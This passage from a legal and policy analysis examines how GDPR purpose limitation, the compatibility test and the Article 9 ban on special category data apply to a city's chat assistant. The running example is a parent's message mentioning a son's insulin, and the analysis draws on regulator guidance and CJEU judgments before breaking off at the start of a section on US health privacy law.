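The theory is most useful to a deployer for listing information flows. The city can write down every transfer that follows a message, find the closest existing practice for each, and note what would break the norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn that a vague parameter leaves the analysis inconclusive, so the list needs to identify recipients by role, such as billing clerk or log reviewer, rather than as "the chatbot".

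| Flow | Nearest existing practice | What would break the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Resident to billing office, through the assistant | A phone call or a visit to the counter | Asking for details the office doesn't need |
| City to the model's provider | An outside call centre | Keeping messages to train models |
| City to staff who check samples of the logs | A supervisor listening to recorded calls | A reviewer discussing a neighbour's conversation |
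| City to its archive, and on to people who ask for records | Filing letters and releasing copies | Releasing the son's illness along with a complaint about the bill |
| One conversation to a later one, through memory, the feature that stores details for reuse | A clerk who remembers a regular visitor | Bringing up the insulin when another member of the household asks about parking |

The list will include flows that the project team hadn't thought of as disclosures, since a resident's message can reach a provider or a log reviewer without anyone deciding to share it. If the middle column is empty, the city has no norm to borrow and has to decide openly what the flow is for and who benefits. Training on residents' messages, for example, would give the provider a better model but bring no noticeable benefit to the boy whose illness is in the data.

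Showing that a disclosure fits its setting doesn't give the city a legal basis for handling the data. The theory has influenced regulators, and Prégent reports that the US Federal Trade Commission followed its method in a 2012 report on consumer privacy. But Diamantis notes that American state privacy laws still rest mostly on notice and choice, under which a company discloses its practices and users either accept them or don't use the service. The GDPR lists its own grounds for handling personal data, and fitting a setting's norms isn't one of them. Even if the billing office uses the mention of insulin exactly as the parent hoped, and the flow fits every norm in the table, the city still has to name a ground for handling a child's health data.

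## Stating a purpose for an assistant that answers anything

The city must state its purpose for handling information about the boy's illness before it can name a legal ground for doing so. Most grounds in the GDPR cover only what is necessary for some purpose, such as a contract, a legal duty or a public task, and nobody can judge what is necessary without knowing that purpose. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data "for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way that is "incompatible with those purposes".

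### Four conditions in one sentence

The Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion on purpose limitation still gives the fullest reading of "specified". Under that reading, a purpose must be detailed enough to show which operations it includes and excludes. The Working Party listed four phrases, all common in privacy notices, that are usually not specific enough without more detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research".

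A purpose is explicit if the organisation has put it into words that other people will understand in the same way. *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) opened in 2024, says that an organisation should state the same purpose in its internal documents and to the people whose data is involved.

Under the ICO's account, a purpose is legitimate only if the organisation has a lawful basis for it and it does not breach other laws, such as contract or intellectual property law. If the city promises in its terms of use to use chats only to deal with enquiries, and then uses them to build a product for sale, it would have a problem under the legitimacy condition even if it has a lawful basis.

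The last condition covers later uses of the data, which don't have to closely resemble the original purpose but must not be incompatible with it. The Working Party thought legislators had chosen the double negative "not incompatible" to allow some flexibility. Under the same sentence of the GDPR, archiving in the public interest, research and statistics don't count as incompatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. This helps a city with a public archive much more than a company that calls the training of a commercial model "research" without a method that would withstand scrutiny.

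### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) sets out a test for judging a new use. An organisation can skip the test if the person consents to the new purpose, or if a law authorises it to protect certain public interests. Otherwise, the organisation must weigh at least five factors, which legislators took largely from the Working Party's opinion. The table applies these factors to two things that could happen to the message about insulin and the water bill.

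| Factor in Article 6(4) | City staff read a sample of chats to correct wrong answers about bills | The provider trains its next model on the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the two purposes | Close, since the checks improve the service the parent used | Weak, since the model will mostly serve the provider's other customers |
| Context of collection, including the person's relationship with the controller | People expect a council to supervise its own enquiries desk | The parent may not know the provider exists, and can't buy water elsewhere |
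| Nature of the data | A child's illness and a card number | The same |
| Possible consequences | A reviewer may recognise the family | The model may memorise details, which are then hard to remove |
| Safeguards | Hidden card numbers, few reviewers, early deletion | Removal of names, which may leave the family recognisable |

Staff checks should pass the compatibility test, and training by the provider probably shouldn't. But the GDPR gives the factors no weights and sets no threshold, so a provider that removed identifying details very thoroughly could argue for a different result. For the ICO, the central question is what the person could reasonably have expected when the processing began. It thinks organisations with a direct relationship to the people concerned will find this easier to answer. For others, it suggests publicity campaigns and prominent privacy information. These can warn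 people before they type anything, but a campaign that starts after collection can't change what people expected when they typed.

According to *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter in an EU training course for data protection staff, an organisation that fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on earlier customer support conversations needs those customers' consent or a suitable basis under Article 6(4). This case is similar to the city's, so the city can't assume that its own improvements are exempt, although reading chats to correct a page about bills is a much smaller step than training a model on them.

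Lawyers disagree about whether a new use that passes the compatibility test also needs its own legal basis. The Working Party held that it does, while Recital 50 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, suggests that a compatible use can rely on the original basis. A careful deployer names a basis for every use anyway, since this adds only one line to a register. The organisation must also tell people about a new purpose before the new use starts, and health details need an additional justification whatever the result of the test.

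### Is "answering users' questions" specific enough?

"Answering users' questions" meets the Working Party's standard better than "improving users' experience" because one can tell what it excludes, such as selling a user's message to an advertiser.

The plural is a weakness, though. A provider could say that training on today's chats helps it answer other people's questions tomorrow, and the phrase would cover that. "Answering the question that this person has just asked" would not cover training, because it ties the use of each message to one reply. The organisation would then have to state and justify training, profiling and advertising as separate purposes.

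When a bookshop collects an address to deliver a book, the purpose determines both which uses are allowed and which data the shop needs. Even the narrower wording, "answering the question this person has just asked", defines the allowed uses clearly but hardly limits the data, because a question can contain anything. Minimisation can therefore do little to restrict what people type into the text box, though the purpose still limits how long the city keeps the message and who can open it.

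An organisation can state in advance why it handles questions sent to an open assistant, because its reason is separate from the user's reason for asking. A parent asks about a bill because it is due, while the city handles the message because it runs a billing service and has to deal with enquiries about it. A strict reader might object that a controller decides why data are collected, and that an open assistant leaves this decision to the user, but that confuses the user's reason with the organisation's.

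How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the setting. The Working Party contrasted a local shop that holds a little information about its customers with a large online retailer that uses complex analytics to target offers, and expected the retailer to give more detail. It also accepted a broad purpose that covers several related operations, but warned against using one to justify activities only remotely connected with it. For a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ask about their health, "answering questions" is a reasonable broad purpose for producing replies, but it can't cover everything else the provider does with the chats.

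### What regulators ask for

France's CNIL comes closest to offering a test for systems with no settled use. Its guidance for AI developers accepts a purpose for a general-purpose system if the developer names the type of system and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. "Developing a generative AI model" fails because it doesn't identify the capabilities, but developing a large language model that can answer questions, draft text, translate, summarise and classify would pass. The CNIL also recommends stating which foreseeable capabilities carry the most risk, which functions the developer has deliberately excluded, and on what conditions others may use the system.

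The test is practical, but it separates only broad kinds of system. Nearly every language model can do the things on that list, so the same statement would fit the models behind a homework helper and a debt collection assistant. The test also deals with development, when a company gathers data to build a system, long before a resident sends a message. A deployer can still use the same form of statement. The city could describe its assistant as a text assistant on the council's website that answers enquiries about rubbish collection, parking, permits and water bills, looks up an account when the resident asks, and gives no medical or legal advice. That statement is much more precise than the provider's could be, because the city has chosen a use.

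The ICO rejected almost the same phrase as the CNIL. It said developers who rely on "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model" would struggle to explain why they needed particular kinds of data, or to show that their interests outweighed those of the people concerned. Its main remedy is to treat collecting training data, building a model and building an application on the model as different purposes, even if one company does all three. For each stage, the organisation should state what personal data it processes and why it needs that data.

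The ICO admitted that purposes are harder to define early on, and expected organisations to be more precise nearer to deployment. This works for its example of an application that answers customer emails. The same passage mentions a general-purpose application that can do any of several tasks, but the ICO doesn't explain how to write a purpose for it. Its December 2024 response to the consultation left its position on purpose limitation unchanged. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then added to UK law a list of reuses that automatically count as compatible, so a British deployer has to check that list as well as the five factors.

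The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, revised its orientations on generative AI in October 2025, adding advice on purpose limitation and a checklist for judging whether a use is lawful. The orientations don't bind a city, but they concern public bodies in a similar position. EU institutions can't rely on the "legitimate interests" ground that companies often use, because the regulation that governs them has no equivalent, and a public authority can't use that ground for its tasks either.

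Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has an outsized role because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on five years of supervising AI, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. In its summary, the Data Protection Commission (2026) counts about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and lists transparency and companies' reliance on legitimate interests for training among its main concerns. Most of these discussions ended in recommendations.

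According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, Meta and LinkedIn had to improve transparency and protections for under-18s when they used EU users' data to train generative models. The DPC's recommendations were not a ruling that either company's processing was compliant. The DPC has also opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' posts to train its Grok models. Purpose limitation is one of the issues, so the outcome could show how much a company may do with material that people wrote for another purpose.

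On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) was blunter in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), which concerns assistants that users connect to their email or private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on what the assistants extracted. The DPC called this "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and "not compliant with the GDPR", and the companies promised not to do it. The DPC has also told companies not to train on special category data unless they comply fully with the GDPR, and several have made commitments on that too.

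The statement covers people who never chose to use an assistant, such as a friend whose email is in the user's inbox. The friend's purpose was to write to one person. The insulin message raises the same issue about a son who sent nothing. However, the DPC's flat refusal concerned connected mailboxes and message services, not everything people type into a chat window. On model training in general, the DPC reminds people of their right to opt out.

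The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (May 2026) cover language model systems from training to deletion. They identify a weakness in purposes that organisations write once and never revisit. Companies use feedback, performance logs and selected conversations to improve a system after launch, and over time this may "blur the boundaries" between the original purpose and later retraining. The draft also warns that completing a risk assessment doesn't make processing lawful, and that sometimes the right conclusion is not to start.

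According to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), a trade press report from September, a later draft of the guidelines is going to the November meeting of the committee responsible for Convention 108 for adoption. The guidelines interpret the convention and would create no new obligations. The draft advises giving each agent, meaning an assistant that can use other software to carry out tasks, only the access its task requires, and keeping permission to read data separate from permission to change or send them. A technician can then enforce a purpose by setting permissions. If the city's assistant looks up water accounts to answer questions about bills, it needs permission to read billing records but not to open housing files.

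The CNIL and the ICO reject a purpose as broad as "developing AI", but neither asks an organisation to predict what users will type. The deployer has to separate its own uses of the messages, which it can do before launch.

### How providers blur their purposes

The most widely used assistants don't clearly separate these purposes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and judged them mainly by California's privacy law. The clearest example is a notice in Amazon's Nova assistant. It allows the company to review and keep conversations to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models", so one clause covers answering the user, building products and training models.

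Data also move between products. Microsoft's policy lists data from its Bing search engine, MSN website and Copilot assistant, and from people's interactions with adverts, as material for AI training. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could draw on stored memories when it sent queries to outside search companies, so a detail saved for personalisation could affect what another company receives. The explanations are also scattered, and the researchers had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices.

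Retention periods should follow from purposes, but several of the policies don't make the link clear. Meta kept information for as long as it needed it to provide products, meet legal obligations or protect interests, which could mean almost any period. Google's default for Gemini was 18 months, but three years for chats that human reviewers had read. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if users had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise. Anthropic's figures are unusual because they show how much longer chats are kept for one purpose, training.

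The finding that all six companies train on chats by default is well supported for five of them. For Amazon, the evidence is the notice in Nova, because the company's written policies don't mention AI training, and the study's own comparison lists its practice as "not specified". The study also contradicts itself on Google, since in one place it reports no clear way to opt out and in another it lists one. A privacy policy shows what a company reserves the right to do, and the company may do less. The policy is still fair evidence about purposes, because purpose limitation depends partly on what the organisation tells people.

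Since May 2025 the uses of chat data have expanded in some ways and narrowed in others. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had used chats for training only when users opted in, announced that it would use them unless users opted out. The study took this change into account. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to select adverts and posts, though not at first in the EU or the UK. The commitments that the DPC secured in December 2026 rule out one planned use, at least in Europe. However, training rules there may loosen, since member states have approved a GDPR change that *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, describes as "creating massive loopholes for AI".

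The study found that companies typically exclude their enterprise customers' data from training, and OpenAI does so unless the organisation opts in. A city that buys an enterprise service is therefore better protected than a resident who uses the consumer version at home. But if an employee pastes a resident's letter into a personal ChatGPT account, the resident loses that protection.

### Splitting the city's assistant into purposes

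The most workable method is to list everything the organisation does with a message and treat each use as a separate purpose. Each use needs a legal basis, a defined set of data, a retention period, and a way to turn it off without turning off the others. If turning off training also disables the assistant, the organisation hasn't separated training from answering.

Companies base many of these uses on legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people affected. The city can't use that basis for its tasks, so it relies mainly on public task, which needs a foundation in national or EU law, such as the legislation that makes the city responsible for water or parking. Consent works for few of the city's purposes, because residents who need a service can hardly refuse a public body freely. It can work for optional extras if residents who decline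 them get the same answers.

The retention periods in this table are the city's own choices, because the GDPR doesn't fix any numbers.

| Purpose | Legal basis | Data | Kept for | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering enquiries about council services | Public task | The current conversation, and the resident's account if they ask about it | One day after the conversation ends | Residents can phone or visit; the city can take the assistant offline |
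| Directing other questions, including emergencies, to the right service | Public task | The message and the reply | One day | The same |
| Keeping official records | Legal obligation | Complaints and other messages that records law covers | The period in the city's records schedule | None while the law requires the record |
| Checking safety, security and accuracy | Public task | Conversations that software flags, and a small random sample | 30 days, or until staff close an incident | Residents can object; the city can stop sampling |
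| Personalisation | Consent, requested separately | Details the resident chooses to save, such as a preferred language | Until the resident deletes them, or 12 months without use | A setting that is off until the resident turns it on |
| Training the provider's models | None | None | Not kept | A ban in the contract, and a setting that the city checks |
| Advertising | None | None | Not kept | Not built |

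The row for directing other questions addresses a problem that the CNIL's formula leaves open. If the city's statement lists only bins, parking, permits and bills, a question about whether a child can manage on half a dose of insulin falls outside every stated purpose, yet the assistant has already received it. The city needs a purpose for handling such questions. It can tell residents that the assistant will read these messages only to suggest the right service and won't keep them for anything else. Records law and safety checks may still apply to a few of these messages.

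The blank rows for training and advertising are there so that the city decides on each use. A blank is also a commitment that an auditor can test. The city's provider is a processor while it handles chats on the city's instructions. If it uses them for its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's duties, and the city has to explain why it shared the data. A contract term that lets the provider use messages "to improve its services" would contradict the blank row for training. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* points out that a deployer understands its own setting but often can't change how the provider keeps data, so the city should check how the provider does this before signing. Running a model on its own computers would give the city more control, if it has staff who can maintain it.

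Safety checks are the hardest row to keep narrow. "IT-security purposes" was one of the phrases that the Working Party rightly called too vague, because almost any use of a chat log might help somebody find a fault. The city can say more precisely that it looks for attempts to misuse the assistant, wrong answers about council services, and signs that somebody is in danger. Residents can object to processing under the public task ground, and the city then has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, but a resident who has been threatening staff shouldn't be able to turn off the checks by objecting.

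In the insulin message, the assistant uses the mention of the illness once, to ask whether the parent wants to contact the team that handles medical allowances. If the parent agrees, that team receives the request and keeps it as part of its own work. The chat copy disappears after a day unless software has flagged the conversation, the sample includes it, or it counts as a record. Nothing about the boy is saved in the parent's preferences unless the parent adds it, and the provider gets no copy that it can use for training.

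Retention periods change how much the city has to protect. If it kept every conversation for five years, as Anthropic's policy allowed for consumer chats used in training, it would hold three million conversations after five years, about 90,000 of them with health details. If it kept them for 30 days, it would hold about 50,000, some 1,500 of them with health details. These figures use the city's assumed rates, but the five-year total would be sixty times the 30-day total whatever the rates.

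The method fails most easily in the storage system. Engineers like to use one log for everything, but a single log has to be kept for as long as any of its purposes requires. If the log is also the official record, a trivial question about bin day could be kept as long as a formal complaint. The city therefore needs a separate store for each purpose, each with its own deletion date and list of people who can open it. When there is a reason to keep a message in the records store or the safety store, software or staff must copy it there and let the original be deleted on schedule.

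## Sensitive details nobody asked for

The city plans to handle most messages under the public task basis in Article 6 of the GDPR. To process the sentence about insulin, it also needs to fit one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise bans organisations from processing special category data. These include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Card numbers aren't on the list, so the parent's payment details need only an Article 6 basis, although they would be far more useful to a thief than the information about insulin.

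None of the ten exceptions covers information merely because the organisation never wanted it. Four judgments since 2022 from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, also make it hard for a deployer to argue that the ban does not apply to information nobody set out to collect. However, none of those judgments concerned a private conversation.

### Four judgments

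In August 2022, the CJEU decided *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, people who received public funds had to declare their interests, and the declarations were published online with information about each person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A partner's name isn't special category data in itself, but readers can deduce something about the declarant's sex life or sexual orientation from it. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that the Court therefore applied the ban on processing special category data to the publication.

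Deductions of this kind are easy to make from a chat. A resident who asks whether her wife can share her parking permit has told the city her sexual orientation. The word "insulin" suggests diabetes without naming it. A filter that looks for a list of diseases and a few words about sexuality would miss both. Unlike the Lithuanian declarations, which anybody could read, the chat goes only to the city and its provider.

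In the next case, Meta had been collecting data about what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts, without publishing it. Germany's competition authority objected in 2019, and the dispute reached the CJEU, which ruled in July 2023. The Court held that Article 9's ban applies whether or not the information is correct, whether or not the company is trying to obtain it, and whether it concerns the user or somebody else. The city therefore can't avoid Article 9 on the grounds that it only asked about water bills.

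The Court also dealt with mixed data. If an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. A chat message fits that description. The parent asks about the bill and mentions the insulin in the same sentence, so under this rule the question about the bill needs an exception too. The rule's reach depends on what counts as a set. If each conversation is a set, the rule affects 1,500 of the city's conversations a month, but if the month's log is one set, it affects all 50,000. This is another reason to keep separate stores for separate purposes.

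The ruling on intention should apply to a chat unchanged, because the Court was interpreting the ban in general. The ruling on mixed data is less certain to apply, because Meta designed a system to track people who weren't addressing it, whereas the parent chose to write to the city. Software can also separate the sensitive details from the rest of the parent's message moments after it arrives.

In the CJEU case *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a pharmacist sued a German rival who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The plaintiff argued that customers had to be able to consent before their health data was used. The Court ruled that the name, delivery address and product details in an order are health data if they allow someone to connect a person with a medicine and its uses. This applies even if the customer might be buying for someone else, because a degree of probability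 that the medicine is for the customer is enough. The Court added that a customer might mention "another identifiable person, such as a family member" in a message about the order, and so reveal information about that person's health.

That remark is the closest the Court has come to the parent's message. Insulin is also much better evidence of an illness than a cough medicine. But a pharmacist knows that every order is for a medicine and can ask for consent on the order form. The city can't do this, because it doesn't know which residents will mention their health. The Court also allowed EU countries to let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR, which matters to a bookshop with an assistant but not to a city.

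Only one of the four cases, decided in December 2025 against the Romanian company Russmedia, was about free text. Somebody had placed a sexual advert on its marketplace, publi24.ro, using a woman's image and personal data without her consent. Russmedia removed the advert within an hour of her request, but it had already appeared on other websites, according to Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) summarises the ruling in *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025). Before publishing an advert, the operator must identify whether the text contains sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advert unless the advertiser can show that the person has explicitly consented or that another exception applies.

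The Court's reasons were narrower than the headline of this ruling, which a deployer may read as requiring every chatbot to screen every message. The Court relied on the danger of putting such data on the open internet, especially where advertisers can stay anonymous. Mondaq, a legal news service, adds that Russmedia counted as a controller partly because it could exploit the adverts commercially and decided how they appeared. The city is a controller anyway, but it publishes nothing when it answers a question about a bill. The duty to check would fit better where text leaves the chat, such as when the city releases records to a journalist, a user creates a public link, or a provider trains a model that might repeat the text.

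### Trying the exceptions on the water bill message

The parent's message contains health data only about the son. For the four exceptions a deployer is most likely to rely on, the table compares this message with one in which the parent mentions their own insulin.

| Exception in Article 9(2) | "My insulin ran out" | "My son's insulin ran out" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The parent can give it in the chat | National law usually lets a parent decide for a young child, but not for an adult son |
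| Data the person has manifestly made public | No | No, and the parent couldn't make them public on his behalf |
| Vital interests | Not while the parent is able to answer a question | Possibly, if the son is too young or too ill to consent |
| Substantial public interest | Only if a law provides for it | The same, if that law extends to other members of a household |

It is hard to say when the city should ask for consent, even though consent looks like the simplest option. A tick box before the chat starts would go to every visitor, including the 97% who, on the city's assumed figures, say nothing about health. It would also ask them to agree before anyone knew what the information was. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU described consent to specific operations whose purposes the organisation has explained accurately and in easily understood terms. Consent to "anything you may happen to type"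 falls far short of that description.

A request for consent immediately after the message would be specific, but the software would have to read about the insulin first. A better moment is when the assistant offers to contact the team that handles medical allowances. The parent can then agree to one use that they understand, and can refuse without losing anything because they can still pay the bill. That consent covers the handover but not the earlier reading. Volunteering a detail isn't explicit consent either. It shows that the parent was happy for somebody to read the message, but explicit consent needs a clear statement about what the organisation may do with the information, which the parent hasn't made.

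The exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" doesn't cover a message typed into a city's assistant, because the person expects only the city to read it. The CJEU held in the Meta case that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to open the data to the general public. Where a website offers privacy settings, the person must have chosen unlimited access, fully understanding what the setting does. If a resident has written about diabetes on a public blog, the exception may cover what is on the blog, but nothing more. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had spoken publicly about his sexuality, and according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, the Court held in a later case against Meta that this wasn't consent to process other data about it.

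Vital interests is the only exception that may fit the son better than the parent. It applies when processing is necessary to protect someone's life and the person concerned is physically or legally unable to consent. A parent with the same problem who can type a message can also answer a request for consent. A child whose insulin has run out can become dangerously ill within a day or so, and the assistant should say so and tell the parent where to get help before it mentions the water bill. The exception would cover that reply, and an urgent call to a health service if the city has set that up. It wouldn't cover keeping the message for a month, because nobody's life depends on the copy.

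The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law that is proportionate and contains safeguards, so the city can't just declare that helping residents is in the public interest. Its lawyers have to find a provision, which might be a law on public bodies' statutory functions or on protecting people at risk, depending on the country. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, has conditions of both kinds. The exception for processing necessary under social security and social protection law could also cover the allowances team, if the allowance comes from such a law, and the exception for legal claims could cover a complaint about a wrongful disconnection.

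Together these exceptions cover most of what the city would want to do with the insulin detail. They don't cover the assistant's first reading of the message, before it has identified what the message contains.

### People who never opened the chat

Consent alone wouldn't solve the problems with the son's information. The message doesn't give his age. A clerk on the telephone could ask, but an assistant that asks for every relative's age will collect more data about more people. If the son is 30, the parent has no authority to consent for him, and the city has health information about an adult who may not want his parents discussing it with the water office.

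Parents don't breach the GDPR by talking about their children, because the law exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption doesn't cover the city when it receives a parent's message. It also doesn't cover a housing officer who pastes a tenant's medical letter into the assistant, because the officer is doing so for work.

The city may also have to tell the son. When an organisation gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned, Article 14 requires it to inform that person, normally within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Regulators have started to clarify what counts as disproportionate, though in guidance for companies that copy text from the web. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) reports two of the EDPB's examples. The exemption would probably cover data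 gathered from many sources over 20 years on thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, but probably not data gathered over two years on a closed group of 5,000 identifiable people.

The city falls between the two. It receives a manageable number of recent messages, but it usually doesn't know the relative's name, and the GDPR doesn't require organisations to collect extra details just to identify someone. Writing to the son at his parent's address would also be a poor way to protect his privacy. The practical answer is a passage in the city's privacy notice about people whom residents mention. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), which criticises the EDPB's approach to scraping, describes notices of this kind as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one", and the son is unlikely to read the city's notice either.

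The most useful protection for third parties is one that works without their involvement, chiefly deleting the detail early. Early deletion also avoids a problem with access requests. If the son asks in five years what the city holds about him, a search for his name won't find a sentence about "my son" in his parent's conversation.

### Warnings and terms of service

The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations into ChatGPT. Its May 2024 report rejects the approach of telling users in the small print not to enter health information and making them responsible if they do. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the passage. The taskforce assumes that people will type personal data into a public chatbot "sooner or later". If the model learns what they typed and repeats it to other users, OpenAI still has to comply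 with the GDPR and "should not argue that the input of certain personal data ...". The taskforce relied on the GDPR's fairness principle, which bars a controller from passing the risks of its business on to the people whose data it handles.

The law firm William Fry, in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, takes the report to mean that a controller essentially can't use terms that make people responsible for their chat inputs. That goes a little beyond the taskforce's own example, which concerned inputs that end up in the model, but the fairness argument isn't limited to training. The city can still write "Please don't include medical details" above the text box, but adding "You are responsible for anything you enter" gives it no protection.

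The taskforce's views were preliminary, and national regulators don't have to follow them. Later decisions have taken the same position or gone further. In the Russmedia case, the CJEU (2025) treated the operator and the advertiser as jointly responsible for the advert but still expected the operator to do the checking. It pointed out that the advert reached internet users only because of the marketplace. The French regulator, the CNIL (2026), still advises people in a poster not to give an AI private or sensitive information such as their name, address, school or passwords. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't release the company that runs the assistant from its duties.

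### What the EDPB would allow a web scraper

Companies that scrape large parts of the web to train models also receive sensitive data they didn't ask for, and regulators have said much more about this scraping than about chat. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a July 2026 draft whose consultation closed on 30 October, accept that controllers may be unable to avoid collecting some special category data. The EDPB draws on a 2019 judgment, *GC and Others*, for a way to deal with the data they can't avoid.

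Moerel and Storm explain that case in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*. Several people wanted a search engine to remove links to pages containing sensitive data about them. They argued that the ban applied to the search engine in full, while the company argued that it didn't apply at all. The advocate general, who advises the Court, thought that checking every page in advance was "neither possible nor desirable". The Court ruled that the ban applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so the company has to check a link when the person concerned asks.

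The EDPB would extend this reasoning to scraping on four conditions, which Sidley and Pinsent Masons both describe. The city's assistant meets some of these conditions more easily than a scraper does, and others less easily.

| Condition in the draft | A company scraping the web | The city's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The activity resembles a search engine's | Arguable, since the company gathers what others have published | Hardly, since residents send the city unpublished details |
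| Collection is incidental, with no intention to collect sensitive data | Yes, if the company leaves out sources such as patient forums | Yes, unless the assistant asks about health |
| It is difficult or impossible to tell whether sensitive data are present | Yes, across a huge number of pages | Only partly, since the assistant reads every message in order to answer |
| The controller takes measures to prevent collection and spread | Filters before, during and after training | A warning, filters and early deletion |

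Lawyers disagree about how generous the draft is. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* takes it to mean that processing leftover sensitive data isn't necessarily unlawful without an Article 9 exception, while Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* stresses that the ban covers incidental processing too. The EDPB's summary supports both points. It requires an exception for special category data, but adds that *GC and Others* "can be relevant" to incidental and residual collection, case by case. A scraper can therefore argue to its regulator that it needs no exception for leftover data, but the regulator may not accept this. The EU's Digital Omnibus proposals would create an explicit exception for such data.

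Privacy World has the best objection to the draft. The Court could be flexible with search engines because they can undo the harm to one person by removing a link. Nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, only filter what comes out, so the EDPB has adopted the flexibility without the feature that justified it. The same reasoning supports flexibility for chat logs, where the city is more like a search engine than an AI developer is. If the son asks the city to delete the sentence about his insulin, and staff can find it, they can delete it completely, provided the message hasn't gone into training.

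The draft doesn't apply to the city directly, because it covers private organisations that scrape the web for training. But it is evidence that the EDPB doesn't think every accidental collection of sensitive data is automatically illegal.

### Would a strict reading forbid the text box?

Read strictly, the Court's judgments mean that the city breaks the law whenever it receives a health detail and no exception applies. The ban begins with collection, regardless of intention, and one sensitive item brings the whole set under it. One objection is that this would make every comments field, public email address and complaints line illegal, which legislators can't have wanted. Moerel and Storm make the same argument about training, saying a strict interpretation "essentially amounts to a ban" on language models.

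Regulators once accepted something close to the objection. According to Mondaq's summary, the EDPB's 2019 draft guidelines on video surveillance didn't treat footage that happened to capture sensitive facts as special category data if capturing them wasn't the purpose. The CNIL's chatbot guidance of February 2021 was more careful. According to Allen & Overy's *France CNIL releases guidance on data protection aspects of chatbots*, a healthcare chatbot needs an Article 9 exception because its operator expects health data. An operator that receives sensitive data unexpectedly in free text doesn't need prior consent, though the CNIL still recommends warnings and regular deletion.

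Both documents predate the Court's four judgments, and the reasoning about video is incompatible with the ruling that purpose and intention are irrelevant. The CNIL's advice is also harder to defend, because it depends on the data being unexpected. A city that runs a careful pilot will know that about 3% of conversations mention health, so it can hardly tell a regulator that it was surprised, even though it can't predict which ones will. It would be perverse if a city that measured nothing were in a better legal position, and the taskforce's assumption that people will eventually type personal data removes most of that advantage.

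Accepting the objection would also create a loophole. If unsolicited data fell outside Article 9, a company could invite people to talk about anything, wait for them to describe their illnesses, and keep the descriptions for advertising without needing an exception. The Court wanted to prevent this kind of result when it refused to let a company's stated purpose decide whether the ban applied.

But the strict reading conflicts with the Russmedia judgment, in which the Court ordered the marketplace to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publication. The operator can't do that without receiving and reading the adverts. If that were already unlawful, the Court would have required the operator to break the law in order to comply with it. The same must hold for a chat assistant that reads a message to find out whether it contains something sensitive. This is an inference from the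 ruling, and a regulator could reply that Article 9 contains no exception for a brief check.

The most defensible position is to apply the ban to each thing the city does with a message, not to the existence of the text box. Receiving the parent's message, recognising the health detail and replying once are hard to avoid and do little harm if the assistant then keeps no record of it. Storing the message, showing it to a reviewer, filing it and sending it to another team each need an exception, because the city chooses to do these things after it has had the chance to notice the mention of insulin.

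This complicates the city's plans. Even if it deleted conversations after a day, it would hold about fifty with health details at any time. A random sample of 1,000 conversations for accuracy checks would contain about thirty more, and the city planned to keep that sample for 30 days, relying only on the public task ground. It must either find a law that supports checking health messages or have software remove the health details before a reviewer sees the sample. Health details are harder to remove than names. In the parent's message, for example, deleting "insulin" but leaving "my son's … ran out" may still let a reader guess.

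## Whether health privacy law covers the conversation

Under the GDPR, the sentence about the son's insulin is health data whether a hospital or a town hall receives it. If the invented city were in the United States, its lawyers would first have to ask who runs the assistant and on whose behalf, because American health privacy law depends on who receives the information. HIPAA doesn't apply to most chat assistants, but several narrower rules may, each under its own conditions.

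### Working out which law applies

An operator can usually find its position by answering four questions in order.

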